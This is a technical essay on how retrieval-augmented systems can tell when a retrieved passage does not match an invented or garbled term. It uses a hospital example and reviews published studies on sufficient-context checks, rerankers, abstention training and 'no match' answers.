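Word matching adds information that the similarity score lacks. If the full phrase "urodynamic carotid stenosis" appears nowhere in the corpus, the term is suspect even when the score is high. The check takes little compute and needs no calibration, but the system first has to extract the term from the question, because the whole question is unlikely to appear in any document even when the term is real.

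A phrase's absence from the text isn't enough reason to refuse a query, because true synonyms and misspellings are missing too. Counting matching words doesn't solve this. The carotid passage contains two of the three words in "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and two of the three in the patient's real query, "blocked neck artery", so both get the same count.

The check is more useful when combined with the score. If the score is high and the exact term is present, the query is probably an ordinary one. If the score is high but the exact term is absent, the query may contain a synonym or a misspelling, or the match may be forced, so the system should compare the meanings of the two names before it answers. The case for a no-match answer is strongest when the score is low and the exact term is absent. The hospital can use its real and invented queries to measure how often each of these interpretations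 is right.

### Rerankers and relevance probabilities

A reranker processes the query and passage together, so its score might separate good matches from bad ones more reliably. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compared three kinds of score on questions that were on topic but had no answer. One of the three came from a question-answering model, which either marks an answer in the passage or indicates that there is none.

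| Score | AUROC on SQuAD | AUROC on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Reranker | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Question-answering model | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The scoring method that did best on each dataset did worst on the other. The question-answering model had trained on SQuAD and the reranker on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, and each did best on the kind of material it had trained on. A published result for a reranker is therefore weak evidence of how well its scores will work on medical leaflets. The hospital would also have to calibrate the reranker's score on its own queries.

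Some newer services return a number labeled as a probability. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, tested two of them, OpenAI's Decisions and a service called Jev, on 300 scientific claims. Each service estimated the probability that a document contained information relevant to assessing a claim. Reordering the top 50 search results by this number raised nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, from 0.641 to 0.754 with OpenAI's service and 0.780 with Jev. Jev took a median of about three seconds per claim, while the original search took a small fraction of a second.

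These results are about ranking. Tatar and Şener didn't choose a threshold or test whether the probabilities were calibrated, for example whether about 70% of the documents scored at 0.7 were relevant. OpenAI's service also gave many documents a score of exactly zero, so no threshold could separate those documents from one another.

Even a calibrated probability measures only what the builder chose to estimate. A document on carotid stenosis is arguably relevant to a query about "urodynamic carotid stenosis", because it helps a reader see what the phrase might have meant. A high probability of relevance would therefore be correct, even though the match is forced. To detect the forced match, the builder would need to estimate whether the passage is about the same concept as the query.

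### A gate that weighs the search against the model

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, studied the decision mathematically. Their simplified system has a memory of labelled examples instead of documents. For each query, a gate decides whether to use the labels of the k nearest examples or the prediction of a fixed model. The decision depends partly on a retrieval-trust weight:

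$$w(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\lVert x-U_{(j)}(x)\rVert^2\right)$$

Here *x* is the query and *U*₍ⱼ₎(*x*) is its *j*-th nearest example. The double bars measure the straight-line distance between them. If all k neighbours coincide with the query, the weight is 1, and it falls towards 0 as they get farther away. The gate uses the retrieved labels when

$$\ell_r(x) + \zeta\,(1-w(x)) < \ell_{\mathrm{LM}}(x)$$

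The two *ℓ* terms are the expected errors of the retrieved labels and of the model, and *ζ* sets the penalty for distant neighbours. The rule uses retrieval only when its expected error is lower than the model's by more than the penalty. Biau and Boyer prove that this is the best all-or-nothing rule for the objective they define. However, the expected errors depend on the true probabilities of the answers, which a working system would have to estimate.

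In an experiment on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the gated system was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 94.4% for retrieval alone and 93.3% for the model alone. The model had been deliberately trained on partly wrong labels. The other experiments used synthetic data, so the gate has not yet been tested on text or invented terms.

We can calculate the weight for the toy corpus by assuming that every embedding has length 1, which makes the squared distance between two embeddings 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. With k = 2, the weight is 0.78 for plain "carotid stenosis", 0.64 for "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and 0.58 for the real question about visiting. The invented term again ranks above a real question, because the weight is calculated from the same distances as the similarity score.

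Biau and Boyer show that as the memory grows, the weight depends only on how far the query lies from the region the stored examples occupy, so wrong labels don't lower it. A large medical corpus has documents all around "urodynamic carotid stenosis", so the weight would be high even though none of them is about that concept.

Even when the gate catches an invented query and rejects the search results, it passes the query to the model, which may explain the term from memory. Jung and Gonen's six open models did this for a third of invented terms when asked what they meant. A RAG system that uses this kind of gate should instead answer rejected queries by saying that it found no match.

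## How to check that a passage is about the thing asked

A similarity score can't show whether a query and a passage name the same thing, so a system also needs to check the text itself. It can compare the question with the retrieved passages before answering, or wait and check the reply as well. If a patient asks about "urodynamic carotid stenosis", an early check lets the system warn the answering model that the carotid passage is only a near match, while a late check can still stop a bad reply from reaching the patient.

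### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a yes-or-no test for the retrieved text, which they call the context. For a question *Q* and a context *C*, the definition is

$$(Q,C)\text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

A plausible answer must be the right kind of thing, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

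Entailment, an older test, checks whether the text supports a known answer. This works on a benchmark with an answer key, but a hospital has no key for a question that a patient has just typed. The two tests can also disagree, because a passage can be sufficient and still support a false answer. For example, a leaflet that wrongly described carotid stenosis as the narrowing of a vein would be sufficient context because it supports a definite answer, but it wouldn't entail the correct definition.

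To test whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They made the set difficult by including contexts that were closely related to the question and often contained the right name, but didn't answer it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0% of the labels when given instructions and one worked example, and 87.0% without the example. An entailment model that also received the correct answers matched 82.6%.

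The 93% figure is 107 of 115 cases, with a Wilson interval of about 87% to 96%. The rater's precision and recall imply that it accepted about four insufficient contexts and rejected about four sufficient ones.

Joren and colleagues also recorded how the leading models of 2024 replied to these questions. The table covers the 52 cases with insufficient context.

| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
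|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

There are so few cases that the highest error rate represents 21 wrong answers and the lowest represents 8. A model can answer correctly despite insufficient context if it remembers the answer from training or guesses well on a yes-or-no question. Neither helps with an invented term, which has no correct definition to remember or guess.

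The simplest way to use the rater would be to decline whenever it labels a context insufficient. Joren and colleagues considered this heavy-handed, because on larger datasets the best models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. They developed selective generation instead. It combines the rater's label with the answering model's own confidence in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the risk of a wrong answer:

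$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 c+\beta_2 s)}}$$

Here *c* is the confidence, and *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The regression learns the three *β* weights from earlier answers. The system declines when the risk exceeds a limit the builder chooses, so a stricter limit means fewer answers but a larger share of correct ones.

Adding the label raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma 2 27B, the gain was above 10% at strict limits on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. This model had no gain on MuSiQue, a harder set of the same kind, because the label had no weight in the regression.

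Selective generation makes sense for questions that a model might answer from memory. For an invented term, the model's confidence can't help and may outweigh a correct "insufficient" label. A builder who mainly wants to prevent false equivalences should let the label override the confidence, at least for questions that ask what a term means.

### Newer tests of the same idea

Today's leading models are much stronger than those of 2024, but newer tests show the same problem in smaller models. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, that were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and some also refused many questions that they could have answered. Qwen3-14B, one of the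 most cautious, answered 40.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused 27.0% of the answerable ones. None of the 12 is a frontier model of 2026, but a hospital that keeps its records on its own computers might well use a model of this size.

The wording of the evidence matters too. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), telling the models to abstain helped when the passages lacked the answer, but not when a passage pointed to a wrong one. Both papers used small models. A forced match has features of both situations, because the corpus has no evidence about urodynamic carotid stenosis but the prompt contains a passage that looks like an answer.

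Chen, Hua and Xiao argue that a separate program should judge the evidence before the answering model runs. Their program, RINSE, adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages, taken together, as sufficient. They tested it on pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without, and counted how often it gave the sufficient case the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. RINSE did so 83.7% of the time across six datasets, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model using the *Sufficient Context* prompt.

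The 78.4% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 93% because the newer test gives half credit for ties, which a yes-or-no rater will produce. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, so a system could run it on every query.

Coverage looks like the most useful of its three signals for an invented term, because the carotid passage doesn't cover the "urodynamic" part of the question. But no result shows whether the signal would give that one word enough weight. Simple word matching would be a poor replacement. On SQuAD 2.0, the share of the question's words found in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but from unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time.

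Stricter judges reject more good evidence. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trained a judge that wrongly accepted only 6.44% of insufficient cases on HotpotQA but also rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. That system searches again after a rejection, so a wrong rejection mostly adds time. If the system refused to answer instead, almost a third of answerable questions would go unanswered.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that uses the check this way. One component reads the retrieved text and a draft answer, lists what is missing and sends the system back to search. In Rashtchian and Juan's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system tries again with "rashes".

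For an invented term, the list of missing information would be useful because it could show that no source mentions urodynamic carotid stenosis. The repeated searching is riskier because each new search may use looser wording, until the carotid passage seems to fit the rewritten question. The product answered 90.1% of questions correctly when choosing among four collections, but that test scored it against known answers and so rewarded repeated searching. A builder should limit the number of searches and always compare the passages with the user's original words.

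### Whether two names mean the same thing

Read strictly, Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context correctly classes a passage on carotid stenosis as insufficient to answer "What is urodynamic carotid stenosis?" The definition allows a reader to combine facts from the text but not to add a connection that the text lacks. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to say where Bob was born. Similarly, nothing in the passage connects carotid stenosis to the invented name.

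The automatic rater could still get this wrong. It is prompted to start by listing questions, including some about "assumptions implicit in the QUESTION". If it checks whether the text mentions urodynamic carotid stenosis, it will find that it doesn't. But if it only checks whether the text defines the condition, it will find a clear definition of a different disease and may call the context sufficient.

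The published 93% doesn't show which is more likely. Joren and colleagues left out FreshQA's false-premise questions when they analysed model responses, and they didn't test invented terms separately. A builder can find out by giving the rater the same carotid passage with a question about carotid stenosis and then with one about the invented condition. Because the passage stays the same, the rater can't get the right result from an irrelevant feature of the text, such as its length. Chen and colleagues built part of their benchmark on this principle.

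A more reliable approach is to ask about the names directly. The identity check has two questions:

1. Does the passage name the queried concept?
2. If not, does any source state that the two names mean the same thing?

The exact-term search described earlier can answer the first question. It should ignore differences in capital letters, hyphens and plurals but must match the term as a whole phrase. A hospital directory might mention urodynamic tests in one line and a carotid stenosis clinic in the next, and a search for the separate words would wrongly count the directory as a match.

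For the second question, the source can be the passage itself, another document in the corpus, a medical thesaurus or the hospital's list of abbreviations. A language model can look for the statement, but it should have to quote the sentence, and a program should confirm that the sentence appears in the source. Otherwise the model could make the false equivalence during the check instead of in the answer. A passage that a model generated for the search, as in HyDE, can't count as a source.

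| Query | Does the passage name it? | Does a source equate the names? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| carotid stenosis | Yes | Not needed | Same concept |
| urodynamic carotid stenosis | No | No | No evidence that they are the same |
| narrowing of the neck artery | No | Yes, the passage gives this as the meaning of carotid stenosis | Same concept |
| carotid stenosys | No | Yes, after a spelling check | Same concept, with the correction shown |

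The misspelling needs its own rule because no medical text will state that "stenosys" means "stenosis". A spelling dictionary can be the source if the typed word isn't a real word and has one obvious correction. The first condition matters in medicine, where "ileum" (part of the bowel) and "ilium" (part of the hip bone) differ by one letter. The rule also doesn't justify removing "urodynamic" from the invented term, because that word is spelled correctly.

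An abbreviation can appear in a source and still be ambiguous. "CAS" may stand for carotid artery stenosis or for carotid artery stenting, a procedure that treats it. Joren and colleagues include a similar case in their definition, where "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in unless the text also rules out Paris, Texas. A system that finds two meanings for an abbreviation should ask the user which one applies.

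The check's main weakness is with real terms that are narrower than the passage. If someone asks about "asymptomatic carotid stenosis" and the passage only discusses carotid stenosis, both answers are no, just as they are for the invented term. The general passage may still help this user. So when the check fails, the system should not treat the two names as equivalent, but it can still show the passage.

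No published study seems to have measured this check on invented terms, but the hospital could use its 400 test queries to find where it fails. None of the 200 invented terms should pass the first question, because the tester has confirmed that they don't appear in the corpus. Any that pass the check must have done so on the second question, so the hospital would only need to read the sentences the model quoted. The synonyms and misspellings among the real terms would show how many legitimate equivalences the check misses.

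### Checking the finished answer

Some systems check the reply instead, often by measuring how similar it is to the retrieved text. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a detector of this type. It averaged three scores, of which the simplest is

$$S = 1-\max_{d}\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{d})$$

where **r** is the embedding of the reply and **d** is the embedding of a retrieved passage. A higher score means a greater suspicion that the reply contains unsupported claims. The other two scores used an entailment model and the similarity of individual words.

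The toy corpus shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the system retrieves only the carotid passage, whose embedding is (2, 0, 0). The false reply that urodynamic carotid stenosis is a narrowing of an artery in the neck might have an embedding of (3, 1, 0) and score 0.05. An honest reply that the documents contain nothing on the term might have an embedding of (2, 1, 1) and score 0.18. The detector would rate the honest reply as more suspect because the false one is closer to the passage.

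Sinha set each threshold to catch about 95% of the replies with errors and counted how many sound replies it also flagged.

| Dataset | Where the errors came from | Sound replies wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0 |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50 |
| RAGTruth | Replies from six language models | 87.7 |
| HaluEval | Replies from ChatGPT | 100 |

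The detector was perfect only on the artificial errors, because a swapped answer is usually about something else and its embedding is far from the passage. On HaluEval, the average score was 0.33 for replies with errors and 0.30 for sound ones, and the detector could catch most of the errors only by flagging everything. A builder who tests a detector on swapped answers will therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

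A language model that read the text did much better than the embedding detector on HaluEval, the only dataset on which Sinha tried such a model. It wrongly flagged 7% of the sound replies (95% interval: 3.4% to 13.7%). Sinha calls this judge GPT-4 in the abstract, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The model caught only 67% of the errors, so comparing it with a detector set to catch 95% isn't quite fair. Sinha estimated that the embedding detector would still flag about 78% of sound replies if it too caught only 67% of the errors.

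Even a 7% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when most replies are sound. In the earlier illustration, the system with no relevance threshold gave 16 false answers to 1,000 queries. At Sinha's rates, the judge would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 984 replies. The embedding detector would wrongly flag about 768 of those 984.

Sinha didn't test false equivalences, and a judge that only compares the reply with the passage would miss some of them. For example, "Carotid stenosis is a narrowing of an artery in the neck" agrees with the carotid passage but is the wrong reply to a question about urodynamic carotid stenosis, so the judge also needs the question. It can then apply the identity check. If the name in the reply differs from the name in the question, the judge should look for a source that equates them and for a sentence in the reply that tells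 the user about the change.

### When every repeated answer comes from the same passage

Another common check is to ask the model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, explains why this can fail in RAG. The chance of a reply *r* to a question *q* depends on which context *c* the search returns:

$$p(r\mid q)=\sum_c p(r\mid q,c)\,p(c\mid q)$$

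If the search almost always returns the same context, that context's term dominates the sum. Repeated replies then differ only in how the model writes from that context, so comparing them doesn't show whether the context was right. Julka calls this failure retrieval-state lock-in.

One of Julka's examples is a question about the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The temple honours Seti I, but the search selects Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple. The model gives the same wrong answer all five times.

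To measure how often this happens, Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer each question five times, on six sets of medical and general questions. With an ordinary similarity search, 59% of the wrong answers showed no disagreement across the five attempts. With a search that also used a graph of entities and their relations, the figure was 42%. These are upper limits for lock-in, because a model can also repeat a mistake from memory or agree on a reasonable answer that the benchmark counts as wrong. The rates varied widely between datasets, from 9% to 84% for the similarity search. On one dataset, 68% of the wrong answers from the similarity search still showed no disagreement after 20 attempts.

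A forced match can lead to lock-in because the same query normally retrieves the same carotid passage every time. Five matching definitions of urodynamic carotid stenosis may therefore mean only that the model received the same passage five times. Disagreement among the definitions would still be a useful warning. To make agreement more informative, a builder could vary the search, for example by removing the top passage from some attempts. If the definition changes or disappears without the carotid passage, it probably came from that passage.

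Julka also tested whether the retrieved text supported the answer. An entailment model labels each of the *K* passages as supporting the answer, contradicting it or neither, and the risk score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{n_{\text{support}}-n_{\text{contradict}}}{K}\right)$$

In the Osireion case, the passages contradicted the answer and the score reached its maximum of 1. A forced match would probably not trigger this warning. If the carotid passage appears to support the false definition and the other three passages in the toy corpus are neutral, the score is 0.375, which is below Julka's limit of 0.5. In one of the study's own cases, a wrong answer to a question about the Baltic Cup passed in a similar way. The replies agreed, the text seemed to support them, and the graph contained a path to the wrong entity.

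A combined rule accepted an answer only if the replies varied little, the passages didn't contradict it and the graph supported it. Of the accepted answers, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But the rule accepted only 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%) and rejected about nine in ten correct answers. More than half of the accepted answers came from the medical dataset on which Julka had tuned the graph score. On the other datasets, 31 of 38 accepted answers were correct. The rule could select a few replies that need less review, but it is much too strict to decide which questions a hospital system should answer.

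### Training the model to notice

Builders can also train the answering model to recognise when the passages don't contain an answer. Joren and colleagues tried a simple version, which failed. They trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. On HotpotQA, the trained model declined 2.0% of questions, down from 9.2% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The other 1,600 examples seem to have trained it mainly to answer.

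*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a more balanced set of examples. In half of them, the retrieved passages included the evidence. In the other half, the evidence was replaced with related passages that didn't contain the answer, keeping the number of passages the same. The passages came from several search methods, so some of the wrong ones were more convincing than others.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model had to state whether the evidence was sufficient, quote it if so, and give an answer. Its reward was

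$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{invalid format}\\0.5 & \text{wrong decision about the evidence}\\1.5 & \text{correctly reports that evidence is missing}\\1.5+R_c & \text{correctly decides to answer from the evidence}\end{cases}$$

where *R*_c is higher when the quoted evidence and the answer match the references. A model that guesses correctly from memory but claims to have evidence gets only 0.5.

The results compare each model before and after training on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and on HotpotQA.

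| Model and dataset | Unanswerable questions declined, before → after (%) | Answerable questions correct, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 42.2 → 74.9 | 78.8 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 60.8 → 66.2 | 89.5 → 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 30.7 → 74.5 | 70.6 → 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 89.2 → 44.6 | 27.4 → 88.9 |

On QASPER, Qwen declined many more unanswerable questions after training, but its score on the answerable ones fell by 4.6 points. Llama showed the opposite change on HotpotQA. Before training, it declined so readily that it got only about a quarter of the answerable questions right. Afterwards, it answered most of them but declined only half as many unanswerable ones. Its overall balance improved, but someone mainly concerned about invented terms might have preferred the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of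 the smaller differences may be due to chance.

GRACE would need one change for use in a hospital. When the evidence is missing, the model may give a warning and then guess from memory, and the reward ignores whether the guess is right. This may help with a real question, but with an invented term such as urodynamic carotid stenosis, it would encourage the model to make up a definition and attach a disclaimer.

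*PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that teaches a model to choose between similar passages. A language model changes the names, places or dates in a passage that answers a question, creating a convincing distractor. Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on questions with both passages in the prompt, and also on examples in which the model planned its reasoning before answering. Its average factuality score across 12 benchmarks (the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of hallucinated ones) rose from 78.4 to 83.8.

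The gain didn't extend to every dataset. On FinQA, which has questions about financial reports, correct answers fell from 89% to 81% and hallucinations rose from 6% to 10%. On HotpotQA, correct answers fell from 96% to 92%. It's also unclear how much the distractors contributed on their own. Kachuee and colleagues report results with each half of the training removed, but in both cases the published factuality score doesn't equal the accuracy minus the hallucination rate.

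PrismRAG's distractors resemble forced matches because they describe a slightly different person, place or event. But every distractor example also contained the correct passage, so the model learned to pick out that passage but not to recognise when it was missing. PrismRAG also removed false-premise questions from one of its benchmarks.

Amiraz and colleagues looked for distractors that were as misleading as possible. One of their methods subtracts the correct answer from the query before searching:

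$$E(q,a)=E_Q(q)-\lambda E_D(a)$$

*E*_Q and *E*_D are the encoders for queries and documents, and *λ* sets how much is subtracted. The subtraction makes the search favour passages related to the question but not to its answer. When the corpus had no good distractor for a question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one, such as a passage that mentions a wrong answer and then denies it.

Training on the most distracting passages gave up to 7.5% higher answer accuracy than training on an ordinary RAG dataset. A reply counted as accurate if it contained the known correct answer, so the gain is for answerable questions. It doesn't show whether the model also got better at declining unanswerable ones.

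Chen, Hua and Xiao object to training the answering model at all. They argue that training mostly teaches a model the limits of its own memory, and that builders have to repeat it whenever they change models. The first objection is strong when the reward depends only on correct answers, but it applies less to GRACE, which rewards the decision about the evidence separately. The second applies to all these methods. A hospital that uses a commercial model also may not be able to train it this way.

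None of these training sets was built around invented names. A hospital that can train its model could build such a set by changing a word in real terms from its corpus, as PhantomBench does, and pairing each new term with the passage about the original. The target reply would say that the documents don't mention the term and suggest the real one as a possible match. The set would also need synonyms and misspellings of real terms, with replies that accept them, so that the model doesn't learn to reject every unfamiliar name. The hospital should keep its test terms out of the training set, because a model that has learned a list of fake diseases may still treat a new one as real.

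## When to answer "no match" and how to word it

Suppose a patient asks about "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and the identity check fails because the system has a passage on carotid stenosis but no source that connects the two names. The system could answer from the passage anyway, reply that it found no match, or say that it found nothing under that name and offer carotid stenosis as something different that the patient may have meant.

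### NIL answers in earlier systems

Researchers faced this choice long before chatbots. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests search and question-answering systems on shared collections of documents. In 2001 its organisers stopped guaranteeing that every question had an answer in the collection. A system returned "NIL" for a question it classified as having no answer there (Voorhees, 2001, *Overview of the TREC 2001 Question Answering Track*).

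NIST's *Main Task* (2002), the data page for that test, lists 49 questions for which NIL counted as correct. It describes them as having "no known correct answer". The word "known" was justified, because participants found correct answers to some questions for which NIST's assessors had found none in the same documents while preparing the test.

Entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, is even closer to the running example. *Learn to Not Link* (2023) defines it as a mapping

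$$\Gamma: M \rightarrow E \cup \{\mathrm{NIL}\}$$

where *M* is the set of names in the text and *E* is the set of entries. A name maps to NIL only when no entry is correct. Without NIL, every name would have to map to some entry, much as a top-k search returns a document for every query.

One of the paper's examples is a journalist called Peter Blackburn. The only Peter Blackburns with entries in English Wikipedia have other occupations, so the correct result is NIL even though the name matches exactly. The identity check can fail in the same way, because a passage can contain the user's exact term and still be about something else.

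The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020) describes four common ways to decide when to return NIL, meaning no match. A system can return NIL when the search finds no candidates or when the best candidate scores below a threshold. It can also rank NIL alongside the real entries, or use a separate classifier to accept or reject the top candidate. Top-k similarity search always returns candidates, so the first method won't work there, but ranking NIL is easy to copy. A builder who asks a model which passage is about the patient's term can include "none of these" among the options.

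*USFD at KBP 2011* (2012) compared two rules on three years of test data. The first returned NIL (no match) when the best score was too low, and the second returned it when the top two scores were too close. The first rule did better every year, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 68, 76 and 71, compared with 59, 60 and 40 for the second. In the rare-disease test described earlier, the gap between the top two scores was the better signal, so a builder should try both.

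Many later systems dropped the NIL ("no match") option. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) notes that researchers often don't consider it. Its test data has no NIL cases, so its systems always treat a name as having a match.

### Why "no match" can be the better answer

A false equivalence comes with a link to a real document, and a patient who has to ask what a term means is unlikely to spot the error. The company behind Consensus, an AI tool that answers questions from scientific papers, promises on its website that "Every paper we cite is guaranteed to be real". That guarantee would rule out invented references but not forced matches, which cite real documents.

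Users can also act on "no match." A patient who learns that no leaflet contains the phrase may reread the referral letter and see that the phrase came from two separate lines. McGill University's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes a 2025 test of Consensus in which the tester asked for summaries of two fake citations from the MAHA Report, a US government report on health. Consensus found neither paper, which is what someone checking a reference needs to know.

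The tester also asked for a summary of the literature on "venous vitreous adenoma", a made-up medical condition. Consensus found no relevant papers and didn't substitute a real condition.

Consensus handled a second invented disease, "rectal meningioma", less well. A meningioma is a tumour of the membranes around the brain, and the tester did not find the phrase in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, or through the search engine DuckDuckGo. Asked about the benefits of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin for this disease, Consensus replied that research was "limited" because a meningioma in the rectum is "extremely rare". The tester allowed that a brain meningioma might conceivably spread there, but found the wording misleading. It claims that the disease exists but is rare, instead of reporting that there are no papers on it.

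The wording of the request may explain the difference. It presented the disease as real and treatable, and it named a real drug and a real type of tumour, so the search probably had plenty of papers to return. But the tester tested each invented disease only once, and also found that Consensus could give different answers to the same question. The two results show that both outcomes happen, but not how often.

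### Objections to saying "no match"

People misremember names, and a patient who garbles a diagnosis usually wants the real one. A bare "no match" would leave that patient with nothing, even though the right leaflet may be the top search result. The reply can therefore mention the leaflet without saying that the two names mean the same thing.

True synonyms cause a different problem, the vocabulary mismatch described earlier. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay gives the example of a search for a dataset on the "cost of living" that finds nothing because the databases' short descriptions use "CPI" (consumer price index) instead. A language model can get round this by also searching for "CPI" and "inflation".

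A system should try synonyms and other spellings before it reports no match, and it should tell the user if it changed the search term. For example, it could say, "I found nothing under 'cost of living', but these datasets contain the consumer price index." The index tracks prices, which is only part of what people may mean by the cost of living, so this wording lets the user decide whether the substitute will do.

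Over-refusal is probably the most serious objection in practice. A tool that often says "no match" about things its documents cover is useless, and users will go elsewhere. In the earlier illustration, a relevance threshold of 0.55 stopped 95 real questions along with 35 invented ones. The objection is weaker when the tool refuses after an identity check fails, particularly if the reply still points to the nearest leaflet.

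Finally, readers can sometimes work out what a coined phrase means from its parts, an argument made in defence of Google's idiom explanations. A system can helpfully explain what "urodynamic" and "carotid stenosis" each mean, but it is inventing if it joins them into a single disease with its own symptoms.

### When answering is worth the risk

Some illustrative payoffs help to weigh these arguments. Let *p* be the probability that the passage is about what the patient meant. If a right match is worth 1, a wrong match costs 4 and a no-match answer scores 0, the average payoff from answering is

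$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p-4$$

If a correct match earns 1 point, a wrong match loses 4, and "no match" scores 0, giving a match has a positive expected score only when *p*, the probability that it is correct, is above 80%. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrong match loses 9 points and falls to 50% if it loses 1.

Scoring every no-match answer at 0 leaves out the harm of over-refusal. Suppose a no-match answer scores −1 when the passage was the right one. Its average score is −*p*, so answering is better whenever 5*p* − 4 is greater than −*p*, which happens when *p* is above about 67%. A builder can account for over-refusal this way without abandoning no-match answers.

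The labelled suggestion is often better than both. Go back to a score of 0 for "no match", and suppose that a right suggestion is worth 0.7, a little less than a direct answer because the patient has to confirm it. If the suggestion is wrong, most patients will ignore it, but some will overlook the label and take it as the answer. If one in twenty does so, at a cost of 4 each, a wrong suggestion costs 0.2 on average. The payoff is

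$$0.7p-0.2(1-p)=0.9p-0.2$$

| Chance that the passage is right (%) | Answer directly | Suggest and label as different | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.50 | −0.11 | **0** |
| 50 | −1.50 | **0.25** | 0 |
| 80 | 0.00 | **0.52** | 0 |
| 90 | 0.50 | **0.61** | 0 |
| 95 | **0.75** | 0.66 | 0 |

With these numbers, the suggestion is the best response from about 22% to 93%. A direct answer is best above that range and a bare no-match answer below it.

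The result depends heavily on whether patients notice the label. If one in four overlooks it, the average penalty for a wrong suggestion is 1, and the range shrinks to between about 59% and 91%. The hospital could measure how often patients overlook the label by showing them a sample reply and asking whether the leaflet is about the condition they typed.

The system also needs an estimate of *p*, which a similarity score doesn't provide. The hospital could estimate it by grouping test queries by identity check result and similarity score, then counting how often the top passage in each group was correct. It should weight queries about real and invented concepts by how often patients send each kind.

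For "urodynamic carotid stenosis", *p* is probably in the middle, because the patient may have meant carotid stenosis, a bladder test or both. Unlike a direct answer about one condition, a suggestion can mention both leaflets.

### What an empty search can support

A no-match answer can be false if it claims more than the search has shown. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a RAG system from components common in industry and sorted its mistakes into 16 types. One question was how much Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, so the correct response was that the system couldn't answer. The generated response was instead that the company "did not raise any funds in December 2018".

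The model had denied something when it only lacked evidence for it. The same mistake could be dangerous in a hospital, for example if a patient asks whether a bladder medicine is risky before carotid surgery and the system answers "There is no risk" when it should say "Our leaflets don't cover this."

A reply can also report that evidence is missing when the corpus contains it. Another question Leung and colleagues used was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The model's reply was that H. Price's sentence was "not mentioned in the provided context" and that the other defendant's four years was longer. The corpus gave Price's sentence as eight years. The search had found that passage, but the reranker placed it too low for the system to pass it to the model.

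The statement about the context was true, but the context didn't show what the rest of the corpus contained. A system should therefore answer "not in this corpus" only after searching the whole corpus for the exact term, its likely misspellings and its known synonyms.

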